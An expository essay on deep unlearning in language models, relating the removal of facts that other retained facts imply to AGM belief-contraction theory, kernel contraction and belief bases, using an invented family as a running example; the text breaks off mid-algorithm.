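# Unlearning a fact that retained knowledge still implies

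## The problem of removing a fact that other facts imply

A language model can stop stating a fact but retain other facts that imply it. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an invented family. A model has learned that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross, that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross, and that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross. Its developers make it forget only the first fact, and it no longer names Wyatt as Camila's child. But anyone who asks it who Wyatt's father and Camila's husband are can still infer that Wyatt is her child.

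Removing either the father or the husband as well is enough to stop the remaining facts from implying the deleted one. Removing both also works, but it deletes a fact the model could have kept. The choice is harder in a larger family. For example, if the model also contains the fact that Xavier's wife is Camila, deleting "Camila's husband is Xavier" alone doesn't help, because the other fact describes the same marriage.

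The *target* is the fact to be removed from the model. Its *supporting facts* are the retained facts that together imply it or make it likely. Wu and colleagues call unlearning superficial when the model loses the target but keeps facts that imply it, and deep when nothing the model retains implies the target. Philosophers and logicians have worked for decades on the same difficulty with beliefs, asking how one gives up a belief that one's other beliefs entail.

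### What unlearning is for, and how it works

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that particular data, facts or abilities no longer influence it, while its other abilities stay intact. The reasons for doing this include privacy, copyright and safety. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to erasure of their personal data, and a model trained on web text may have memorised some of it. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey by Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), mentions a fine of 15 million euros that Italy's data protection authority imposed on OpenAI in 2024, which a court later overturned. It also mentions the newspapers that have sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of their articles. On safety, developers may not want a model to give every user dangerous knowledge of, for instance, biology, chemistry or cybersecurity.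 The obvious remedy is to retrain the model from scratch without the unwanted data, but *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, by Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), points out that this is often prohibitively expensive.

Most methods therefore start from the finished model and adjust its weights with a little more training. They require a *forget set*, the data whose influence they aim to remove, and usually a *retain set*, the data whose influence they aim to preserve. Ordinary training lowers the model's loss, a number that is high when the model gives low probability to the correct text. Gradient ascent instead raises the loss on the forget set. Because the loss has no upper limit, the updates can keep raising it long after the model has stopped giving the unwanted answers, and they start to damage its language in general.

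Negative preference optimization, or NPO, is a repair for this. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, borrowed the idea from methods that train a model on pairs of better and worse answers. They kept only the worse half of each pair and put the forget examples there. For a question x and an unwanted answer y, the loss is

−(2/β) · log σ( −β · log [ P(y|x) / P₀(y|x) ] )

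averaged over the forget set. Here P is the probability that the current model gives to the answer, P₀ is the probability that the original model gave it, σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1, and β is a positive constant. Training lowers this quantity. As P falls far below P₀, the expression flattens out towards zero and the push on the weights fades. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) credits NPO's greater stability to this floor.

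Developers commonly add the ordinary loss on the retain set to either method, so that each step makes the forget examples less likely while keeping the retain examples likely. Xu and colleagues report that in tests of NPO on TOFU, a benchmark about fictitious authors, putting more weight on the retain loss at first improved both the forgetting and the model's general ability, but beyond a certain point it weakened the forgetting.

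These losses are computed over a list of items and don't depend on which facts imply others. They may even make things worse in the Flores case, because if the marriage and Wyatt's father are in the retain set, the retain loss trains the model to keep the two facts that imply the target.

### Facts, rules and closure

To make "give away" precise, Wu and colleagues write each fact as a triple of an object, a relation and another object. The target is (Camila Flores, child, Wyatt Ross). A knowledge base is a set of such triples. A rule licenses a step from some triples to another:

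(X, husband, Z) ∧ (Y, father, Z) → (X, child, Y)

With Camila as X, Wyatt as Y and Xavier as Z, the rule derives the target from the two retained facts. The *deductive closure* of a knowledge base is the smallest set that contains the knowledge base and to which the rules can add nothing. Applying the rules repeatedly until no new triple appears produces this set. Starting from the two retained facts, the rule above adds the target, and a second rule, (B, father, A) → (A, child, B), adds that Xavier's child is Wyatt. Superficial unlearning removes the target from the knowledge base but leaves it in the closure.

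These rules do not always hold. Wyatt could be Xavier's son from an earlier marriage, which would make Camila his stepmother. One of the benchmark's 48 rules even counts a daughter's husband as a child. But a guess that is nearly always right still reveals who Camila's child is about as well as a proof would.

### Belief sets, belief bases and three kinds of change

The theory of belief change has a more general notion of closure. For any set A of sentences, Cn(A) is everything that follows logically from A, and Cn is called the *consequence operation*. It meets three conditions. Cn(A) always includes A, adding sentences to A never removes a consequence, and taking the consequences of Cn(A) adds nothing new. The second condition causes the difficulty here, because once the retained facts imply the target, adding information can't undo the implication, and at least one of those facts has to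 be removed.

The family rule has to be a separate sentence among the beliefs because it is not built into Cn. There are now three candidates for removal: the fact about the father, the fact about the husband, and the rule. Wu and colleagues hold their rules fixed and remove only facts.

A *belief set* K is a set of beliefs that contains all its consequences, so K = Cn(K). It is enormous and includes "Camila's child is Wyatt or the moon is made of chalk", along with endless other sentences that nobody has ever considered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) reports the philosopher Isaac Levi's view that a belief set represents a person's commitments, and that people often fail to believe everything their beliefs commit them to. A *belief base* is a smaller set of independently held beliefs, without their consequences.

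The difference between belief sets and belief bases matters for unlearning. Suppose one model was trained on the facts about the marriage and the father and also on the fact that Camila's child is Wyatt, while another was trained only on the first two facts. If both also have the family rule, their belief sets are identical but their belief bases differ. Removing either supporting fact would also remove the target fact from the second model, but the first would keep it because it learned that fact directly.

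A belief set K can change in three basic ways. *Expansion* adds a belief p and everything that then follows, and removes nothing: K+p = Cn(K ∪ {p}). *Contraction*, written K÷p, gives up p, leaving a part of K that no longer implies p. *Revision*, written K∗p, adds p and removes whatever would contradict it. Revision can be defined as giving up the negation of p and then adding p: K∗p = (K÷¬p)+p.

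Unlearning is closest to contraction. A developer who wants to protect Camila's privacy does not want the model to insist that Wyatt is *not* her child. That would be revision. Model editing, which overwrites one fact in a model with another, is also roughly revision. Park, Lim and Choi (2026) make the same distinction in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, where withdrawing a statement removes the assertion without adding its negation. As the Flores case shows, several parts of K may fit the description of K÷p, and the theory's postulates are meant to narrow the choice.

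The theory has roots in philosophy and computer science. Levi posed many of its problems in the 1970s and supplied much of the formal framework. Programmers needed ways to update databases, and in 1979 Jon Doyle described truth maintenance systems, which track the reasons for each stored belief as assumptions change. Carlos Alchourrón and David Makinson came to the subject from changes in legal codes, where repealing a provision does little if other provisions imply it. With Peter Gärdenfors, who had worked on conditional sentences, they published the 1985 paper that set out what became the standard theory, known as AGM after their initials. AGM describes what a rational change must look like more than how to carry one out. Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, note that it gives little guidance on algorithms and that exact computation is intractable in the worst case.

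### Is a model's knowledge a set of beliefs?

A language model is a large array of numbers, so it may be unclear what it means for one to believe something. One definition relies only on behaviour. Under the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's criterion, which *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) adopts in similar form, a model believes something if, when asked directly, it consistently says so or says things that fit with it.

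Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, argue that reliable answers are not enough to show that a model has beliefs. People learn about the world from dictionaries, and about wildlife from tracks in the snow, but neither the dictionary nor the snow knows anything. Hofweber and colleagues argue that truth is the standard of correctness for beliefs. A false belief is defective simply because it is false, while there is nothing wrong with falsely imagining oneself as a head chef. On this view, the standard for the internal states of a model trained only to predict text is fit with the training data, so those states are not beliefs even if they represent the world. Later training that rewards truthful answers can change that. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, think it is a mistake to infer how a system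 works from what its training aims at. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans track the truth at least some of the time. Herrmann and Levinstein would look inside the model for a representation of truth and ask to what degree it is accurate, coherent, uniform and used by the model.

This disagreement matters little for unlearning. Camila's privacy suffers as much from a model that only stores information as from one that has beliefs, provided that someone can extract the two supporting facts and combine them. Contraction theory doesn't depend on beliefs either, since it grew partly out of work on databases and legal codes. But it requires a definite set of sentences to start from, and the analogy with models is much weaker on that point.

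Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) observe in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* that a model has no explicit catalogue of the entities and relations it has learned about. Testing every possible triple would take far too much computation, so they draw candidate facts from Wikidata, a public database, and have the model answer yes, no or unknown to each. This gives only an estimate of K, which can be dangerously incomplete because it leaves out any supporting fact that the model knows but the investigators didn't think to ask about.

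It may be unclear whose beliefs K should contain. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, raise the possibility that a model simulates many authors and expresses different authors' views depending on the context. A change made in one context might then not carry over to another.

Hase and colleagues point out that AGM theory covers only full belief, whereas a model assigns probabilities. Applying the theory to a model therefore requires someone to choose a cut-off for belief. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) trained classifiers on the internal activations of 12 models to sort statements into believed, disbelieved and neither. They used the lowest probability among the believed statements as the threshold for belief, then measured how often a belief stayed above it when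 paired with another statement that the model did not reject. The strength of a belief on its own typically accounted for less than half of the variation in this stability. So a fact that looks secure on its own can drop out of K when it is paired with another statement. Inferences between facts can also be a matter of probability. In an example from Wei and colleagues, a model no longer names a person as a company's chief executive but still describes them as overseeing operations, attending board meetings and signing executive decisions. None of these facts entails that the person is chief executive, but together they make it likely.

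Models also do not reliably work out what follows from the facts that remain. Park and colleagues told ten open-weight models to choose the candidate with priority or, if none had it, the one with the highest score, and then withdrew the priority. When the same candidate also had the highest score, and so was still the right choice, the models answered correctly only 46.7% of the time. When the choice should have changed, they were right 93.1% of the time. The withdrawals took place in conversation and did not change the weights, so the result bears only indirectly on unlearning. It is still evidence against treating a model as if it held all the logical consequences (Cn) of what it knows.

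Finally, what a model appears to know depends on how the question is worded. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) put rephrased versions of the same questions to 13 models, with random sampling switched off. Up to 23% of questions changed between right and wrong, and up to 47% of the sets of paraphrases drew conflicting answers. The newest models in the study, GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3, are well behind those of late 2026, which may be more consistent. The models often answered at least one version of a question correctly, so a test that checks each fact with one set question, such as "Who is Richard Perry to Reid Perry?" in the benchmark of Wu and colleagues, can miss facts the model knows. Someone trying to piece together a removed fact can keep rephrasing, so for unlearning it seems right to count a supporting fact as part of K if any reasonable wording brings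 it out.

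## How contraction theory gives up an implied belief

Even when it is clear which beliefs belong to K, crossing one off does not always get rid of it. A smaller version of the Flores case shows why. Take the marriage between Camila and Xavier for granted, which leaves two statements:

- a: Wyatt's father is Xavier.
- b: Camila's child is Wyatt.

Someone who believes a and the rule a→b ("if a, then b") has the belief set K = Cn({a, a→b}). The target is b.

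K contains infinitely many sentences, but most repeat others in different words. If its sentences are built only from a and b, K contains eight distinct beliefs: a, b, a∧b (both are true), a∨b (at least one is true), a→b, b→a, a↔b (a is true exactly when b is), and the trivial truth that b is either true or false.

Deleting b leaves the other seven beliefs. They include a and a→b, which together imply b, so the set no longer contains all its consequences. Adding the missing consequences restores K, including b. Deleting a→b along with b doesn't help either, because a and a↔b remain and also imply b. Anyone who deletes beliefs one at a time has to continue until the remaining beliefs no longer imply b, and the final set depends on which beliefs they delete. Gärdenfors (1992), in *Belief Revision*, points out that logic alone gives no reason to prefer one choice to another.

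### Six conditions on a contraction

Gärdenfors had started with general conditions that any contraction should meet, while Alchourrón and Makinson had studied one way of constructing contractions. *On the logic of theory change* (Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, 1985) joined the two approaches. The table gives the six basic conditions, or postulates, for a belief set K and any sentences p and q. Cn(∅) is the set of logical truths, which follow from no assumptions.

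| Postulate | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K÷p = Cn(K÷p) | The result contains everything that follows from it. |
| Success | If p ∉ Cn(∅), then p ∉ Cn(K÷p) | The result does not imply p, unless p is a logical truth. |
| Inclusion | K÷p ⊆ K | The result contains no new beliefs. |
| Vacuity | If p ∉ Cn(K), then K÷p = K | If K did not imply p in the first place, nothing changes. |
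| Extensionality | If p↔q ∈ Cn(∅), then K÷p = K÷q | Logically equivalent targets give the same result. |
| Recovery | K ⊆ (K÷p)+p | Adding p back restores every original belief. |

Success makes an exception for logical truths because every set of beliefs implies them. Gärdenfors states the postulate in a slightly weaker form, which only requires that p be absent from the result. Removing b alone would satisfy this form but fail Closure, so the two postulates together exclude superficial removal whichever form one uses. Some authors doubt that every belief should be removable on request and have studied operations without the Success postulate.

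Under vacuity, contraction leaves K unchanged if K does not imply the target. A model that learned only a and the rule, and never saw the target itself, is not exempt, because a and the rule together imply the target.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection to inclusion, that people usually stop believing something because they have received new information against it, and this information belongs in the result. *Characterization of AGM Belief Contraction in Terms of Conditionals* (Bonanno, 2023) gives the example of a prosecutor who believes that a defendant is guilty because he confessed, then discovers that the confession was extorted and becomes open-minded about his guilt. She has lost her belief that he is guilty but gained a belief about the confession. The objection has less force for unlearning, since a request to erase a fact is not evidence that the fact is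 false.

Extensionality guarantees the same result for two wordings of the target only if they are logically equivalent under Cn. "Wyatt's mother is Camila" and "Camila's child is Wyatt" are not equivalent unless Cn includes rules about mothers and children. If those rules are ordinary beliefs, a contraction can satisfy all six postulates by giving up the second sentence, keeping the first, and dropping the rule that connects them. A developer would hardly accept that as forgetting, so Cn has to include such rules.

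The first five postulates allow an operation to discard everything except the logical truths whenever it removes a belief. Only Recovery prevents this, by requiring the result to keep enough that adding p back restores the rest of K. Recovery is also the most disputed of the six postulates.

### Remainders, selection and intersection

The postulates restrict the result without producing one. Alchourrón and colleagues also gave a construction, *partial meet contraction*, which has three steps.

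The first step is to find the remainders. A remainder is a subset of K that does not imply the target p, but would imply it if any other member of K were added. K⊥p denotes the set of all remainders.

In the example, b has two remainders. The first keeps a. It must drop a→b and a↔b, because either of them together with a implies b, and it must drop b and a∧b, which imply b on their own. It can keep a∨b and b→a, since they follow from a, so this remainder is Cn(a). The second keeps a→b. It must drop b and a∧b again, along with a. It must also drop a∨b, because if at least one of a and b is true, and a implies b, then b is true either way. It can keep b→a, which together with a→b is equivalent to a↔b, so this remainder is Cn(a↔b). There are no others, because any part of K that doesn't imply b is contained in one of these two. Each contains four of the eight beliefs.

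In the second step, a *selection function*, written γ, picks the best remainders. It can pick one or several, but must pick at least one. The third step keeps only the beliefs that all the selected remainders share:

K÷p = ⋂ γ(K⊥p)

If p is a logical truth, there are no remainders, and K stays as it is. Arló-Costa (2006), in *Rationally Choosing Beliefs*, suggests that one can see the third step as a way to resolve ties. When several remainders are equally good, keeping only their common part avoids an arbitrary choice.

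In the example, γ has three options. If it selects only the first remainder, contraction keeps the belief about Wyatt's father and removes the rule. If it selects only the second, contraction keeps the rule and removes the belief about Wyatt's father. If it selects both, the result is their intersection, Cn(b→a), which contains neither and leaves only the belief that *if* Camila's child is Wyatt, then his father is Xavier.

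A *maxichoice* contraction always selects exactly one remainder, while the *full meet* contraction always selects all of them. Contracting K by b has two possible maxichoice results, Cn(a) and Cn(a↔b), and one full meet result, Cn(b→a). With only two remainders, no intermediate selection is possible, but larger belief sets allow many. Gärdenfors judges that maxichoice generally keeps too much and full meet far too little.

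In a richer language, a remainder also keeps weaker versions of the beliefs it drops. Gärdenfors imagines a database which implies that a bird in a trap is white, because the bird is a swan from Sweden, Sweden is part of Europe, and all European swans are white. The bird turns out to be black. Someone who gives up the generalisation about swans still has to decide whether to keep "all European swans except the one caught in the trap are white". Similarly, if the family rule applies to every family, a person can give it up for the Rosses alone. This weakened rule and the belief about Wyatt's father do not together imply b. Booth and Meyer, in *Belief Change*, cite a theorem that any part of K that does not imply the target lies inside some remainder, so at least one remainder contains both the weakened rule and the belief about his father.

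### Why every result keeps b→a

All three results in the example contain b→a, although it was not a separate belief at the start. It is in K because a implies it, and it remains even when contraction removes a.

To see why, suppose that a remainder lacked b→a. A remainder is as large as it can be without implying b, so adding b→a would make it imply b. The remainder must therefore already contain the belief "if b→a, then b". Classical logic counts a conditional as true whenever its "if" part is false, so if b were false, b→a would be true, and b would then have to be true as well. Since b cannot be false if the remainder's beliefs are true, the remainder already implies b, which contradicts the definition of a remainder.

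The argument works for any target p and any belief q in K, so every remainder and every intersection of remainders contains p→q. Recovery follows because adding p back to a set that contains p→q yields q. In *Belief Revision Theory*, Fouillard, Taha and colleagues (2026) proved this step and the other theorems of the 1985 paper using Isabelle, a program that checks proofs.

### The representation theorem

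The main result about the construction is that an operation on a belief set is a partial meet contraction if and only if it satisfies the postulates of Closure, Success, Inclusion, Vacuity, Extensionality and Recovery.

One half of the theorem is that the construction satisfies the postulates. Remainders of a belief set contain all their own consequences, and so does the common part of any such sets, which gives Closure. No remainder implies p, so their common part can't imply it, which gives Success. Inclusion holds because everything in a remainder comes from K. Vacuity holds because K is its own only remainder if it doesn't imply p. Extensionality holds because logically equivalent targets have the same remainders, and the previous argument proves Recovery. The proofs by Fouillard and colleagues also show what each postulate requires of the logic. Closure, Inclusion, Vacuity and Extensionality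 hold for any Cn that meets the three general conditions. The proof of Recovery needs the usual logic of "if" and "not". The proof of Success also needs compactness, the property that whatever follows from a set of sentences follows from finitely many of them, to guarantee that a remainder exists whenever p is not a logical truth.

Conversely, for any contraction that satisfies the six postulates, there is a selection function that produces the same results. It selects every remainder that contains K÷p. The intersection of these remainders therefore includes K÷p, and it remains to show that it includes nothing else.

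If the contraction gave up a belief q along with p, recovery implies that K÷p contains p→q. Adding the reverse conditional, q→p, to K÷p gives a larger set that still doesn't imply p. If it did, K÷p would imply that p or q is true. Together with p→q, this would imply q, which the contraction removed. So the larger set lies inside some remainder. That remainder contains q→p but does not imply p, so it cannot contain q. Since it contains all of K÷p, it is one of the selected remainders, so q is not in their common part.

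The theorem rules out a result that many people would find natural. Someone asked to stop believing b might forget who Wyatt's father is and keep the rule, which leaves Cn(a→b). This set does not imply b, contains nothing new and contains all its consequences. But adding b to it gives only Cn(b), which doesn't include a, so the set fails Recovery. Partial meet contraction can't produce it because the set lacks the rule's converse, b→a. A person who keeps the rule has to keep the converse too, and critics of Recovery object to requirements like this one.

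### Admitting worlds in which the target is false

The same operations are easier to picture in terms of possible worlds. In this theory, a *possible world* is a complete description of how things might be, which specifies whether every sentence is true or false. A belief set corresponds to the worlds in which all its beliefs are true, so the fewer beliefs a person has, the more worlds they regard as possible.

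With two statements there are four worlds: (a, b), (a, not-b), (not-a, b) and (not-a, not-b). K allows only (a, b). To stop believing b, a person has to allow at least one of the two worlds in which b is false, (a, not-b) and (not-a, not-b).

| Worlds added to (a, b) | What the person now allows for | Remaining beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| (a, not-b) | Xavier is Wyatt's father, but Camila is not his mother | Cn(a) |
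| (not-a, not-b) | Neither Xavier nor Camila is Wyatt's parent | Cn(a↔b) |
| Both | Either of these | Cn(b→a) |

Under the general rule in the Stanford Encyclopedia, removing p from K keeps the worlds that K allows and adds one or more worlds in which p is false. If K already allows such a world, nothing changes. The contractions that follow this rule are exactly the partial meet contractions. Maxichoice contraction adds one such world, and full meet contraction adds all of them.

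This picture explains several postulates. Inclusion holds because contraction only adds worlds, which can only remove beliefs. Success holds because p is false in at least one of the added worlds. Recovery holds because p is false in all of them, so restoring p eliminates exactly those worlds and leaves the person with K. Cn(a→b) is unusual because one of the three worlds it allows is (not-a, b), in which Camila's child is Wyatt but the father is someone else. The target is true in that world, so allowing it does not help remove the target.

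Under Bonanno's test, a belief survives if the person holds it now and also holds it on the supposition that the target is false. Here, the person supposes that Camila's child is not Wyatt and considers whether Xavier would still be Wyatt's father. Someone who thinks he would, perhaps because Xavier could have had a son before the marriage, keeps a and gives up the rule. Someone who concludes that Xavier is not the father either keeps the rule and gives up a, and someone who can't say gives up both.

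### Consistent choices across targets

Nothing in the six postulates requires a person to choose in the same spirit from one target to the next. Two supplementary postulates deal with this by considering the removal of a conjunction:

- Conjunctive overlap: (K÷p) ∩ (K÷q) ⊆ K÷(p∧q). A belief that survives the removal of p and also survives the removal of q survives the removal of "p and q".
- Conjunctive inclusion: if p ∉ K÷(p∧q), then K÷(p∧q) ⊆ K÷p. If giving up "p and q" costs the person p, then whatever survives that also survives the removal of p alone.

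In the example, the conjunction a∧b has three remainders, Cn(a), Cn(b) and Cn(a↔b). Suppose a person who has to give up a∧b selects Cn(a) and so loses b. If the same person has to give up b instead, the remainders are Cn(a) and Cn(a↔b), and suppose they now select Cn(a↔b). Each choice is acceptable under the six basic postulates, but together they violate Conjunctive inclusion. The person is like a diner who orders fish when the menu has fish, meat and soup, but orders meat when the soup has run out. Arló-Costa makes the comparison with economics explicit, treating γ as the kind of choice function economists use to infer preferences from choices, with the remainders as the available options.

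A second representation theorem shows that a contraction satisfies all eight postulates exactly when it is a partial meet contraction whose selection function always picks the top remainders in one fixed, transitive ranking. Transitive means that if B is at least as good as C, and C is at least as good as D, then B is at least as good as D. Gärdenfors notes that, given the eight postulates, K÷(p∧q) always equals K÷p, K÷q, or the beliefs these two have in common.

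The ranking can also apply to worlds, an idea that Booth and Meyer trace to Adam Grove. The worlds that K allows rank as the most plausible, and the others follow in order of plausibility, with ties permitted. To give up p, a person adds to K's worlds the most plausible worlds in which p is false. If it seems more plausible that Xavier had Wyatt with another woman than that neither Xavier nor Camila is Wyatt's parent, the person adds only (a, not-b) and ends with Cn(a). If the two seem equally plausible, the person adds both worlds and ends with Cn(b→a).

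After contracting by a∧b, a person may still believe one of the two statements. A developer whose forget set contains two facts usually wants to remove both. Contracting by a∨b would remove both, because each fact implies a∨b, but it would also remove the belief that at least one of them is true, which may be more than the request requires.

### What remains to choose

Closure and Success together require that the target, unless it is a logical truth, must not follow from what remains, but there can be many ways to achieve this. When K settles every statement, each non-empty set of worlds in which the target is false gives a different acceptable result. The small example has two such worlds, and so three results. If the marriage is no longer taken for granted, there are three statements, about the father, the husband and the child. The target is then false in four worlds, which gives 15 results.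 Holding the family rule fixed, as Wu and colleagues do, excludes the world in which the father and husband are as stated but the child is not Camila's. That leaves three worlds and seven results. With ten independent facts and no fixed rules, the target is false in 512 worlds, and the number of results is 2⁵¹² − 1, which has 155 digits.

The supplementary postulates do not reduce these numbers for any one target. They require a person's choices to fit a single ranking of worlds, but for any set of worlds the person adds, some ranking places exactly those worlds right after the ones K allows.

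So the choice has to come from outside the logic. Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by their *entrenchment*, or how reluctant one should be to give them up, partly because computing the remainders of a real belief set takes an overwhelming amount of work. But Almeida and Casals find that AGM theory offers limited guidance on how to obtain such a ranking from users, data or experts.

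## Kernels and cuts: which supporting facts must go

Much of the freedom in choosing a contraction comes from treating every logical consequence as a belief worth keeping. The ten independent beliefs that allowed 2⁵¹² − 1 results as a belief set allow only one as a belief base: the original list without the target. The disjunctions and conditionals that account for the difference are not in the base, so there is no need to choose which of them to keep.

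The construction from remainders also works for a base, using subsets of the base instead of K. In the smaller Flores case, suppose the base contains only the belief that Wyatt's father is Xavier and the rule "if Wyatt's father is Xavier, then Camila's child is Wyatt". The remainders are the belief alone and the rule alone. A person can now keep just the rule, the natural result that Recovery excluded for belief sets. The converse rule, "if Camila's child is Wyatt, then Wyatt's father is Xavier", is lost with the belief about the father because nothing else supported it.

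### Two people who agree on everything

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls beliefs "merely derived" if they belong to the belief set but not to the base. In its main example, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a proposal to subsidise the steel industry (p) and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it (q). Abe's base is {p, q}. Bob's is {p, p↔q}, so he expects Smith to vote for the proposal only because he expects her to follow her party. Each base implies everything in the other, so the two belief sets are identical.

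Then both learn that the party will not support the proposal. Abe replaces p with its negation and still expects Smith to vote in favour. Bob makes the same replacement, keeps p↔q, and concludes that she won't. If they only stop believing p, without accepting its negation, Abe still believes q, while Bob no longer has a view on Smith's vote.

A theory of belief sets can reproduce this by giving Abe and Bob different selection functions. But then they differ in their rule for choosing remainders, whereas with belief bases they differ in what each believes independently.

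The same goes for two models that learned different facts about the Floreses but have the same belief set. Querying a model for each fact directly, as Wu and colleagues do, doesn't separate the facts it memorised from those it infers when queried. That hardly matters in their experiments, because they trained the models on every fact in the benchmark. For a model trained on web text, the resulting list would mix the two.

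### Kernels and incisions

Hansson's *Kernel contraction* (1994) starts from the beliefs that have to go, whereas remainders show which can stay. A *kernel* for a target is a set of beliefs that implies the target but stops implying it if any member is removed.

Suppose that a model holds four facts about the Flores family:

- T: Camila's child is Wyatt.
- D: Wyatt's mother is Camila.
- A: Camila's husband is Xavier.
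- B: Wyatt's father is Xavier.

T is the target, and the rules D→T and A∧B→T stay fixed. The kernels for T are {T}, {D} and {A, B}. The set {A, D} also implies T, but it isn't a kernel because D alone implies T.

An *incision function*, written σ, selects at least one member of every kernel and nothing that lies outside the kernels. *Kernel contraction* removes exactly what σ selects. If F is the base and F⫫p is the set of kernels for a target p, then

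F÷p = F \ σ(F⫫p)

where the backslash means "without". This always removes the target unless it is a logical truth. Any finite set that implies the target contains a kernel, since one can keep dropping members the implication doesn't need until every remaining one is necessary. If each kernel has lost a member, what remains contains no complete kernel and so cannot imply the target.

In the example, T and D must both go because each is a kernel by itself. At least one of A and B must go as well. A developer who removes T and D but overlooks the marriage and the father leaves one route to the target open.

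Ribeiro and Wassermann (2008), in *On the Relation Between Remainder Set and Kernel*, use the word *cut* for a set that contains at least one member of each kernel. A cut is minimal if no smaller part of it is a cut. They state a theorem that the remainders of a base are exactly the sets left after removing a minimal cut. Here the minimal cuts are {T, D, A} and {T, D, B}, which leave the remainders {B} and {A}. Anyone who has found the kernels can therefore compute the remainders without further logical inference.

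### When a contraction removes too much

Kernel contraction can remove more than necessary. Suppose the model also holds W, "Xavier's wife is Camila", and a third rule, W∧B→T. The kernels are now {T}, {D}, {A, B} and {W, B}. T and D must be removed in any case, which leaves five possible incisions.

| Removed besides T and D | Facts left | Kind of contraction |
|---|---|---|
| B | A, W | Maxichoice |
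| A, W | B | Maxichoice |
| A, B, W | None | Full meet |
| A, B | W | Kernel contraction only |
| B, W | A | Kernel contraction only |

The last two rows are not partial meet contractions, because neither result is a remainder or the common part of several remainders. Removing B already breaks both two-member kernels, so removing A or W as well achieves nothing. *On the Link between Partial Meet, Kernel, and Infra Contraction* (Booth, Meyer and colleagues, 2014) reproduces an example of Hansson's with the same pattern of kernels. The example shows that kernel contraction is the more general operation, since every partial meet contraction of a base is a kernel contraction, but some kernel contractions are not partial meet contractions.

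The *Relevance* postulate excludes this waste. If contraction removes a belief q from the base F, there must be a set F′ such that

F÷p ⊆ F′ ⊆ F, p ∉ Cn(F′) and p ∈ Cn(F′ ∪ {q}).

In other words, one can start from what remains, perhaps put back some other beliefs, and reach a set that doesn't imply the target but would if q were added. In the fourth row, only W is left. The only sets that contain W and do not imply T are {W} and {A, W}, and adding A to either of them doesn't produce T, so removing A violates Relevance.

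A weaker postulate, *Core-retainment*, drops the requirement that F′ contain everything that remains. The set {B} then justifies removing A, because A and B together imply T, even though B has also been removed. Hansson proved that Relevance, Success, Inclusion and Uniformity together characterise partial meet contraction of a base. Uniformity requires the same result for any two targets that follow from exactly the same subsets of the base. If Core-retainment replaces Relevance, the four postulates characterise kernel contraction instead.

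A stricter condition, *Fullness*, requires that restoring any one of the removed beliefs by itself would bring the target back. The third row fails this condition because B and W are also gone, so restoring A alone doesn't bring the target back. Rocha and Wassermann, in *Postulates Here, Postulates Everywhere*, identify Fullness as the property that distinguishes maxichoice contraction. They add that the usual complaint about maxichoice, that it keeps too much, doesn't apply to belief bases.

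Booth and colleagues favour the more permissive kernel contraction. They prove that its results are exactly the sets between the common part of all the remainders and some single remainder. They argue, for a related case, that if both extremes are acceptable, anything in between should be too. In the table, if a person may keep nothing or keep both A and W, they would also be allowed to keep W alone. Hansson adds that kernel contraction is better suited to repeated changes. For unlearning, though, the extra removals do not improve privacy.

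### Deep unlearning is a contraction

Wu and colleagues define deep unlearning in terms of the deductive closure. Let F be the facts a model holds, R the set of rules, and Ω(F, R) everything the rules can derive from F, including F itself. An unlearning method that removes a set of facts U has deeply unlearned the target p if

p ∉ Ω(F \ U, R).

A *minimal deep unlearning set* is a set U that meets this condition but has no proper subset that does. That is, p ∈ Ω(F \ U′, R) for every U′ ⊂ U.

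Wu and colleagues do not mention the theory of contraction, but their minimal deep unlearning sets are the minimal cuts, and removing one always leaves a remainder. If U is a minimal deep unlearning set, then F \ U does not imply p. Any subset of F that strictly contains F \ U results from removing only a proper part of U, so by minimality it implies p. F \ U is therefore a maximal subset of F that does not imply p, which is the definition of a remainder. Conversely, if F \ U is a remainder, it does not imply p, and removing only a proper part of U would leave a larger set, which does imply p because remainders are maximal. So U is a minimal deep unlearning set.

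Minimal deep unlearning is therefore maxichoice contraction of a belief base. Deep unlearning that need not be minimal only requires that U contain a cut, so a method that also deleted every birthplace in the model would still satisfy it.

This equivalence holds for a weaker logic than the one in the original theory. Ω satisfies the three general conditions on Cn, but it only derives facts from other facts, never statements containing "or" or "if". Once names replace the variables, each rule is a *Horn clause*, with one or more facts on the left of the arrow and a single fact on the right. According to Booth and colleagues, the theorems about base contraction still hold under this restriction, because they require only that adding premises never removes conclusions and that every conclusion follows from finitely many premises.

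The theory of belief sets does not carry over to Horn logic. A contraction can satisfy the six basic AGM postulates only if the logic is *decomposable*, which roughly means that for any part of what a person believes, something weaker than the whole restores the whole when combined with that part. Horn logic lacks this property, so the theory of belief bases is the better guide for facts and rules like those of Wu and colleagues.

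Treating the rules as fixed also affects which facts must go. If the rules were ordinary members of the base, the kernels would be {T}, {D, D→T} and {A, B, A∧B→T}. A minimal cut could then remove T and both rules, and leave D, A and B in place. With that cut, the model would have to forget how mothers are related to their children, in every family it knows about, to protect one fact about Camila. Anyone who extracted D, A and B could still apply the rules themselves and infer T.

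### Tracing the supports of supports

To find a minimal deep unlearning set, Wu and colleagues first build a set that is large enough and then prune it. The building step works backwards from the target:

1. Put the target on a list of facts to remove.
2. Take a fact from the list and find every way in which the rules derive it from facts in the closure.
3. For each derivation that does not yet use a listed fact, choose one of its premises at random and add it to the list.
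4. Do the same for each newly listed fact until there are none left to examine.
5. Remove the listed facts from the model, ignoring any that it never held separately.

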